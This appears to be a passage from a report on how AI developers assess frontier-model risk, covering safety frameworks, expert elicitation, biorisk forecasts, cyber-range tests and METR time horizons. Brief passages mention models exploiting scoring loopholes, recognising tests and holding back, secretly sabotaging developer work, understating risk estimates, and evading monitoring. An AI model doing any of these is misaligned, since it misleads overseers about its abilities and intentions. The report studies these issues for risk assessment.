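|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| 8 | Amazon |
| 7 | Magic |
| 6 | xAI |
| 5 | Naver, NVIDIA |
| 4 | Cohere |

Magic and xAI rely most heavily on benchmarks, but they are among the five companies whose policies do not commit them to drawing out a model's full abilities. This is a weakness in method because a low benchmark score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance.

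Otherwise, the ranking is a poor measure of quality. Half the companies have every element, but their thresholds range from Meta's detailed scenarios to the two areas of hazardous capability on G42's initial list. Any comparison of documents also reflects what companies publish more than what they do, since a company can add a missing element by writing a paragraph.

Anthropic's review of its first year under its original policy shows how far practice can diverge from a written policy. The policy required a safety margin large enough that a model would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic found that its evaluations in one area weren't explicitly designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. Some evaluations also lacked basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step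 or taking the best of several answers, and one round finished three days late. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. But someone judging only the written policy would have given the company credit for a margin it didn't know how to measure, and might have marked it down for later removing the requirement.

Published commitments still matter because outsiders can hold a company to them, whereas a company can drop an unpublished practice without anyone noticing. The best evidence comes from comparing the text with what the company did when following it became inconvenient.

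OpenAI's handling of Astra can be compared with its framework, which requires it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August, after OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical but before it confirmed this, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under stricter security, while many other tasks stayed paused. OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the Critical threshold wasn't the only reason for these measures.

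This was costly, though less than a complete halt, which the framework did not yet strictly require. OpenAI also found gaps in its earlier understanding of the risk. It had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal uses it considered most dangerous, leaving out some other runs in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring, which required an estimated 20% or so of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and said it needed a broader approach than its current framework. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

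Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review will cover compliance, not substantive outcomes, so it could show that Anthropic produced the assessments it promised but not that it chose the right tests.

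## Expert elicitation and scenario workshops

Several developers' frameworks call for experts to assess a model. If a company consults a few specialists informally, their answers may depend on who speaks first, who is most senior and how each person understands the question. Formal elicitation reduces these effects and leaves a record that others can check. Scenario workshops need many of the same experts, who describe how events could unfold instead of giving numbers.

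### From separate opinions to an estimate

In a Delphi study, each expert answers alone and gives reasons. A facilitator circulates the answers without names, and the experts then revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to change one's mind. But experts may move their answers towards the middle of the group's without learning anything, so agreement in the last round doesn't show that the group is right.

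The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that doesn't aim for agreement. Murray and colleagues used it in their study of AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each question, experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then met online to discuss their differences, and afterwards each gave a final estimate alone. The team fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers, so someone who was 60% sure of a range contributed a wider distribution than someone who was 95% sure of the same range.

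The discussion is partly meant to catch misunderstandings. In an earlier pilot of the method, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had to exclude two experts' answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that the experts had misread the question (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025).

Neither procedure reveals which experts deserve the most trust. In Roger Cooke's classical model, a method that dates from around 1990, analysts test the experts first. They include "seed" questions whose answers they know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Here are invented results for two experts on 20 seed questions:

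| Where the true answer fell | Ideal result | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Above the 95% value | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.62 | 0.0001 |

To get the calibration score, analysts calculate

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*),

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers in each interval, and *p* is the share that should be there. The result is 1.8 for expert A and 20.4 for expert B. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which analysts look up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

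They also score informativeness, meaning how narrow an expert's ranges are, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Expert B, whose 90% ranges missed the truth half the time, would need to be more than 4,000 times as informative as A to get the same weight, so in practice B would have almost no influence.

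Seed questions, whose answers are already known, should resemble the real questions. An engineer's accuracy in estimating known failure rates for pumps may help predict their accuracy for a new valve. It's much harder to find a seed question that resembles the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic.

Murray and colleagues gave all nine of their cybersecurity experts equal weight, but checked whether experts who disagreed with the group also gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation between disagreement and range width ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This test is much weaker than Cooke's because it compares experts with the group, and the whole group could be wrong.

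### How pooling changes the answer

Suppose three experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 3.7%, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 1%. A company that had promised to stop at 2% would have to stop if it used the arithmetic mean, but could carry on if it used the geometric mean.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
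|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be the one who understands the risk. A one-in-three chance that the true figure is 10% adds 3.3 percentage points to the mean, however small the other estimates are. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts are estimating the same quantity and tend to be wrong by some factor, too high about as often as too low. One very high estimate can dominate the arithmetic mean, as in the second row, and one very low estimate can reduce the geometric mean tenfold, as in the third. Assessors should therefore choose the rule before they see the estimates.

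The order of the calculation also affects the result. If one expert expects 100 successful attacks a year costing $100,000 each, and another expects 1,000 costing $1 million each, their totals are $10 million and $1 billion, which average $505 million. Averaging the attacks and the costs first and then multiplying them gives only about $303 million, because it ignores that the same expert was pessimistic about both. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing all the numbers for each simulation from a single expert and then mixing the results.

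This mixing works like an arithmetic mean, so a few high estimates can dominate. In the ransomware case, the panel's headline figure for the risk with AI was a mean, and it exceeded more than three quarters of the simulated results. The median would have been much lower, though neither figure is wrong.

### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Respondents estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how this risk would change if AI models reached various levels of ability.

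| Situation | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Unlike benchmark scores, these estimates can be converted into expected deaths, which a government can compare with the cost of screening DNA orders. For example, an increase from 0.3% to 1.5% in the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

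But the increase may not all be due to the ability in the question. If experts learned that AI had matched the virologists by early 2026, they would also conclude that AI was progressing quickly, and might expect other dangerous abilities to follow. Oddly, the estimated risk is slightly lower when AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza than when it does well on a troubleshooting test. The difference may be noise, and it's a reason not to read much into small gaps between the figures.

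Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025. The participants had carefully estimated what would follow from AI reaching this level, but most were wrong by at least five years about when it would happen.

A second survey makes the 1.5% forecast harder to interpret. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 77 people, collected after August 2025, when o3 had already met the condition. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion without killing 100,000 people. If the first panel's conditional forecast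 had been a good guide, the second panel's estimate should have been closer to 1.5%. The two panels had different members, and some of the second may not have heard about o3's result. Still, experts may be poor at predicting how a test result will change their estimates.

### Checking forecasters against a trial

The second survey also included questions whose answers would soon be known, which is rare in this field. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, was running a randomised trial of whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work. The forecasters predicted how many novices would complete three core tasks.

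| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts in the table are medians. The typical forecaster expected AI models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The actual result is imprecise, since 5.2% corresponds to about four people. The true rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%, but hardly 27%.

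The virologists did worst, possibly because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The evidence for this ranking is weak because only 17 virologists took part and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Generalist forecasters weren't at a disadvantage, at least on this question, although participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted whether generalists could handle such technical questions.

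Together, the two surveys suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test about laboratory work and overestimated how much it would help people do the work. A developer that had asked them only about test scores would have concluded that they were too relaxed, or too worried if it had asked only about practical help.

The trial also supplied seed questions, which have known answers. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 of them and looked separately at the most accurate 15 people, who included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group. Selecting the best scorers is close to what Cooke recommends, and it changed the estimate surprisingly little. Within the whole group, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold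 gap that picking the better forecasters doesn't remove. Being good at predicting novices' laboratory skills may also have little to do with being good at predicting terrorism.

After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second time lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Estimates also moved closer together. The forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, so some of this may be the convergence that occurs in any Delphi study.

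Estimates also differ between panels. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, reports that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. An organisation can therefore influence the overall estimate by choosing who is on the panel, even if it doesn't affect how they answer.

### Turning hacking scores into risk

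Another problem, which the cyber studies try to solve, is that a panel's estimate is out of date as soon as a better model appears. Murray and colleagues ask what would follow if some model could solve a given test task, rather than asking about a particular model. Assessors can then look up the answer for each new model.

Their pilot covered one step of one attack, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large American company tries to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The team invited 20 experts, of whom seven answered every question in a two-hour workshop. For each of five tasks from Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, the experts assumed it was the hardest task a model could reliably solve. They had seven and a half minutes to estimate alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

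The experts estimated that the models of early 2025 raised the attackers' chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. They disagreed widely, which is unsurprising given that they had little time and that hacking puzzles are very different from criminal operations. They assumed that the attackers had full access to the model's abilities, so the estimates exclude any effect of safeguards.

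The later and much larger study covered nine scenarios, but the human panel worked on only one, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert then checked the results for implausible values. They used the model to limit costs, since the full set of scenarios needed thousands of estimates.

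On the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If three quantities were each 70% lower, the result would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3% of the human estimate. The humans aren't necessarily right, but someone who used only simulated experts would report a much smaller risk.

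The simulated experts also gave some answers that can't be right. They sometimes predicted less harm from a model that could solve a harder task, although they had been told that it could solve all the easier ones too. In two scenarios, the total risk came out lower with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their giving narrower ranges than the baseline. The second cause is an artefact, because a narrower range can lower the average without any change in the actual risk. If an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 1% chance of costing $100 million, the average is about $2 million, and leaving out the unlikely outcome halves it.

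Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that assessors would be using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems. A model that recognised the purpose of the questions might have reason to give low estimates of risk. Even if its estimates were good, officials might not accept them.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has used a simpler form of elicitation to help decide whether its models could automate AI research. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it surveyed 16 of its employees. None thought that better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The question matched the threshold that Anthropic had to rule out at the time, and the respondents knew both the work and the model.

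The sample was very small. Even if 17% of eligible staff believed that the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The unanimous answer from 16 people is therefore compatible with a sizeable minority who disagree. The respondents also worked for the company that would have had to act on a positive answer, and people interpret "entry-level researcher" differently. A Delphi study with outside experts and a few seed questions would have addressed most of these problems, but it would have taken some weeks.

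### A network with no planted way in

People who design security tests have to judge what an attacker could do, and the results can surprise them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. AISI then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a route for an attacker to find.

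AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models compromised a hardened test network in every run they completed, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the result measures their capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that after the test, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

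This is a warning about relying on experts to list the ways an attack could happen. Threat modelling and elicitation both begin with such a list, and a route that nobody thought of gets no probability. But it's only indirect evidence about how good experts' probabilities are, because leaving out a planted route is different from predicting that no route exists. AISI could test its designers' judgement on the next network by asking each of them, before any model tries, how likely a model is to get in and by what path. This would take almost no effort and would produce the kind of seed question that AI risk assessment lacks.

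The gap between the two model generations also shows how quickly an estimate can become outdated. An expert who had seen GPT-5.6 Sol fail every time would have needed a good reason to predict that GPT-6 Astra would succeed every time.

### What happens in a scenario workshop

Scenario workshops are better suited to events that nobody has listed. The organisers start with a decision, such as how a developer should restrict access to a model that is very good at hacking. Participants name the forces that could affect the decision, then pick those that are both important and uncertain. Here, they might pick how soon a rival releases a similar model without safeguards and how quickly companies repair their software. They consider two possibilities for each, which makes four combinations, and small groups write an account of how each combination could come about.

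The participants then test the plan in all four futures. For example, restricting access might work well if rivals are slow, but might achieve little and annoy customers if rivals are fast. Finally, the participants choose signs that would show which future is approaching, such as the average time companies take to install a security update.

The UK Government Office for Science developed five scenarios for 2030 in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (October 2023). It based them on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and whether countries cooperate. The scenarios ranged from AI that is highly capable but unpredictable to AI that disappoints. The office intended them to help officials test policies and didn't present any of them as a forecast.

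Role-play exercises add opponents to a scenario. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game that researchers have run with officials, companies and academics, players act as governments and AI developers and decide each turn what to build, share or restrict. After 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported that races between players repeatedly made the situation more dangerous. A role-play can show how a sensible policy fails when others respond to it, which no test of a model can do. But the designers write the rules, and if the rules reward speed, players will race whether or not real companies would.

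Scenarios can also mislead people about likelihood, because a detailed story is easier to believe than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less probable. A future that requires five independent developments, each with a 50% chance, has about a 3% chance of happening. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for combining scenarios with estimates. Decisions that involve trade-offs need estimates, but estimates made without scenarios leave out parts of the risk. Even the combination tends to give a lower bound, since the total covers only the scenarios that someone chose to include.

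Under the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, release decisions depend mainly on what a model can do and how good its safeguards are. A workshop could influence such a decision only indirectly, for example by changing what the company tests. The closest known case of either method informing a release decision is OpenAI's consultation of forecasters about GPT-4, but that was elicitation, not a workshop, and it concerned competition rather than the model's danger.

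### Old methods, little used

Touzet and colleagues found in 2025 that most public estimates of AI risk went no further than measuring what models can do. Procedures for eliciting expert estimates already exist, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses them to estimate the risks of power plants, so the immaturity of AI risk science can't fully explain this. But AI is a newer subject, and a good procedure can't make up for a lack of qualified experts. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that few people know both AI and a field such as virology well enough to give meaningful estimates.

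Slowness is the most obvious of the other explanations, but it only accounts for why developers don't convene a panel for every release, not why they would go without one altogether. A company that releases a model every few weeks can't hold a two-month Delphi study for each one, but it could do this work before the final training run, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes. Experts would decide which tasks a model would have to solve to raise the odds of a given attack by, say, ten percentage points. After training, the company would only need to test the model on those tasks. The malware pilot shows that a rough version of such a study takes an afternoon, plus preparation.

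A developer could also object that nobody can check the experts' answers. The Active Site trial partly supports this objection, since the typical forecast was five times too high on a question much easier than the probability of an epidemic. But the objection applies at least as strongly to what developers do instead. A company's conclusion that a model doesn't provide "significant" help to attackers is also an expert judgement, and it's harder to prove wrong than a numerical forecast. The forecasters' error in the trial could be detected only because they had written down numbers. Similarly, Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the damage doesn't rise, a review can find the mistake.

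A developer that doubts the precision of its risk estimates can still publish them as ranges. The UK's National Risk Register sorts threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks into broad bands of likelihood and impact. Similarly, a developer that doubted it could tell a 0.3% risk from a 0.5% risk could publish a band from 0.1% to 1%.

The remaining explanation, which Collman and colleagues favoured, is that the numbers would be awkward. A company that published an estimate like the 1.5% above would have to explain why that risk was acceptable, and the figure would compare badly with the limit in US aviation rules. An estimate would also make it much more obvious that developers hadn't stated how much risk they were willing to accept. As Campos and colleagues point out, outsiders were left to guess this from the developers' choice of safeguards.

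There is also evidence against this explanation, since some of the available numbers are favourable to developers. The experts thought that strong safeguards and DNA screening would bring the risk back to 0.4%, close to the baseline, and forecasters lowered their estimates after the Active Site trial. A company that cared only about its image could quote these figures. However, the 0.4% depends on a screening law, which AI companies cannot pass themselves, and a company that publishes a good number this year will have to explain why it has none to publish next year. Awkwardness is also a better explanation for not publishing an estimate than for not making one, since a company could use a private estimate to decide where to spend its safety budget.

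A more mundane reason is that a probability is of little use in applying the frameworks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected the cyber thresholds in developers' frameworks and found that most describe abilities, such as automating attacks on well-defended targets. If a panel told one of these companies that its model would cause an expected $500 million of damage a year, the company could not tell from its threshold whether that was too much. Magic comes closer than most with a threshold that includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws, but that is still not a probability of harm.

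Anthropic's survey fits this explanation. The company asked experts, and accepted subjective answers from a small sample, when those answers could help rule out that a threshold in its policy had been crossed. Developers wrote these policies themselves, so they also chose not to give probabilities a role in them. Stating an acceptable level of risk would give developers a reason to find out whether they were below it.

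## Benchmarks and trend extrapolation

Most developers' thresholds describe abilities, so a developer mainly needs to know what its model can do, and benchmarks are the quickest way to find out. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A developer can run it on each new model, and on several versions during training, then compare the scores with those of older models. Results from red-teaming and expert panels are harder to compare over time because they also depend on who took part.

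Benchmarks are expensive to build but cheap to reuse, so their cost per model depends on how many models they can test. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost $1 million. That comes to $40,000 per model if the benchmark is used on 25 models, but more than $330,000 per model if models master the tasks after three releases.

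Developers can also use benchmark scores to forecast the capabilities of models that don't exist yet, which red teams can't test. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted future scores on three benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. It predicted a model's general capability rating from its release date, then predicted its benchmark scores from that rating. It made separate forecasts for models with basic tools and prompts and for models with carefully optimised ones.

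Safety frameworks have increased demand for capability tests, because a developer that promises to act when a model reaches a certain ability needs a way to test for it. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

### From a score to a risk

Assessors who use a benchmark to judge risk must first infer from the score what the model can do outside the test. They must then infer from that ability how much harm is likely.

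A benchmark score overstates a model's ability if the test is tidier than real work or if the model has found a loophole in the scoring. It understates the ability if the testers prompted the model badly or if the model recognised that it was being tested and held back. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 it became more common for models to look for loopholes and to recognise tests.

Two models with the same score can also differ in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade was 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2's, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

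A test that is too easy can still help rule out danger, but only while models fail it. A model that can't solve self-contained hacking puzzles probably can't break into a well-defended company either.

The second inference, from ability to risk, depends on facts about the world that testing the model can't reveal. Suppose a model's score on a hacking test rises from 40% to 80%. If criminals already have equally good tools, the risk hardly changes. The risk could even fall if software companies get the model first and use it to fix security flaws in their products.

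### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tries to make scores easier to interpret by expressing them in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete with 50% reliability. It doesn't measure how long the model can work unattended, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

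METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describe the procedure. METR had about 230 tasks before it updated them in November 2026. They mostly involved software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and took people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times, it used estimates.

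METR then runs each model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* determines how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, *p* forms an S-shaped logistic curve. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

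For a model with an invented time horizon of 10 hours and *β* of 0.6, the curve implies the following:

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 99% | 17 seconds |

The last row shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks. But the table shows that a 50% horizon is a poor measure of reliable performance. A criminal who can move on to another target may be satisfied with a 20% success rate. A model secretly sabotaging its developer's work might need to succeed almost every time, because one failure could expose it.

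Repeated attempts help less than one would expect from a 50% success rate. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. But when METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore solve only about two thirds of such tasks.

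METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real jobs. The people it timed knew as little about each project as a new employee would, and someone familiar with the work would be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In follow-up work, METR found that AI performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

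The estimates became much less precise as models approached the limit of what the tasks could measure. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to about seven hours, mostly because this removed a few tasks on which the model did very well. The estimate also fell, from 12 hours to nine, when the data were changed so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. It fell even though the model's performance was now strictly better, because removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper.

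### Extending the trend

The extrapolation uses successive models. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months from a starting value of *H*, then after *m* months it will be

*H* × 2^(*m* / *d*).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's latest figures in November. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The average doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was closer to seven months.

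| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon after one year | 270 hours | 89 hours |
| Horizon after two years | 2,700 hours | 290 hours |
| Time to reach a working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 18 months |
| Time to reach a working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |

The choice between the recent and the long-run trend changes the forecast time horizon threefold after one year and ninefold after two. The starting value matters less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that errors in the human task times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the current horizon were 2.3 times shorter, models on the faster trend would reach a horizon of one working year only about four months later. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version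 of the analysis.

Even a steady doubling of time horizons may not represent steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI models and found little difference between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether there is another range over which difficulty barely rises beyond the longest tasks METR has tested.

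One forecaster's experience shows how hard it is to judge a trend from a few new results. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra, who works at METR, called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November the longest time horizon was 27 hours. The forecast now looks quite good, though METR has changed its tasks since it was made, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

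The trend has also become influential well beyond METR. Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* notes that researchers and businesspeople often share the chart and that Transformer itself regularly cites it. Organisations may therefore use the chart partly because their readers already know it, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory of copying would predict.

### Progress where answers are easy to check

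METR's new tasks included some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

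This difference is a problem for extrapolation because developers train models most intensively on tasks that a computer can mark, and benchmarks mostly contain such tasks too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Extending a coding trend to biological weapons could therefore exaggerate the danger. The Active Site trial, in which AI models gave novices no significant help with laboratory work, is consistent with this.

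Companies' records of their own work suggest that the gap may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times the length OpenAI measured in its internal work and 41 times the length Google measured in its own. But Naam, a commentator, estimated the METR-style figures from the models' scores on a general index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's.

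Using a measure that doesn't saturate isn't a complete solution either. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers can calculate it for every model, and it doesn't depend on a fixed set of tasks that models could eventually master. But it is measured before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

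Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, it misses improvements from reinforcement learning, and developers can change the figure by altering their training or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also encourage more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The summary gives these figures, in which lower loss and a higher index are better:

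| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have treated GPT-4.5 as the most advanced of the four, although its index score is 12 points below o3's. Anthropic proposes combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This covers more of the risk than loss does, but using several measures also makes it easier for a company to emphasise the one that suits it.

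Assessors also need information besides test performance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures describe actual conditions inside the company, so drawing conclusions about loss of control from them takes fewer steps than drawing them from a coding score. Outsiders can't collect them without the company's cooperation, though Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access.

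### What replaced the saturated tests

The cases below show what organisations did when a test could no longer rule out danger. In some of them, the test had become uninformative near a threshold even though models hadn't reached a perfect score.

| Test | When it stopped being enough | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers' biological tests | 2025 | Additional safeguards at release |
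| Anthropic's tests for automated AI research | February 2026 | Judgement, including a staff survey; from April, a combined benchmark index |
| METR's software tasks | February to May 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks in November |
| AISI's simulated company network | April 2026 | Harder networks |
| OpenAI's preliminary cyber evaluations of Astra | August 2026 | Red-teaming by experts |

The biological case is the hardest to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release could not rule out that several new models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. The developers added safeguards and released the models. An uplift trial would have addressed the question more directly, but it takes much longer. The safeguards were a reasonable response to the risk and also kept the releases on schedule, so we can't tell from this case whether the developers chose their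 methods because they suited the problem or because they were convenient.

Anthropic's first replacement, the staff survey, fits the schedule better because it could quickly provide a conclusion about Opus 4.6. But the company also published its extra report on sabotage risk, so it wasn't using old scores to reassure people.

The later replacement follows more clearly from the risk, because Anthropic's threshold for automated research now depends on the pace of AI progress, which a test can't measure once every model scores near 100%. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the method, Anthropic's April evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview introduced an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Its statistical method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so assessors can add a harder test and place its results on the same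 scale, provided that some models have taken both old and new tests.

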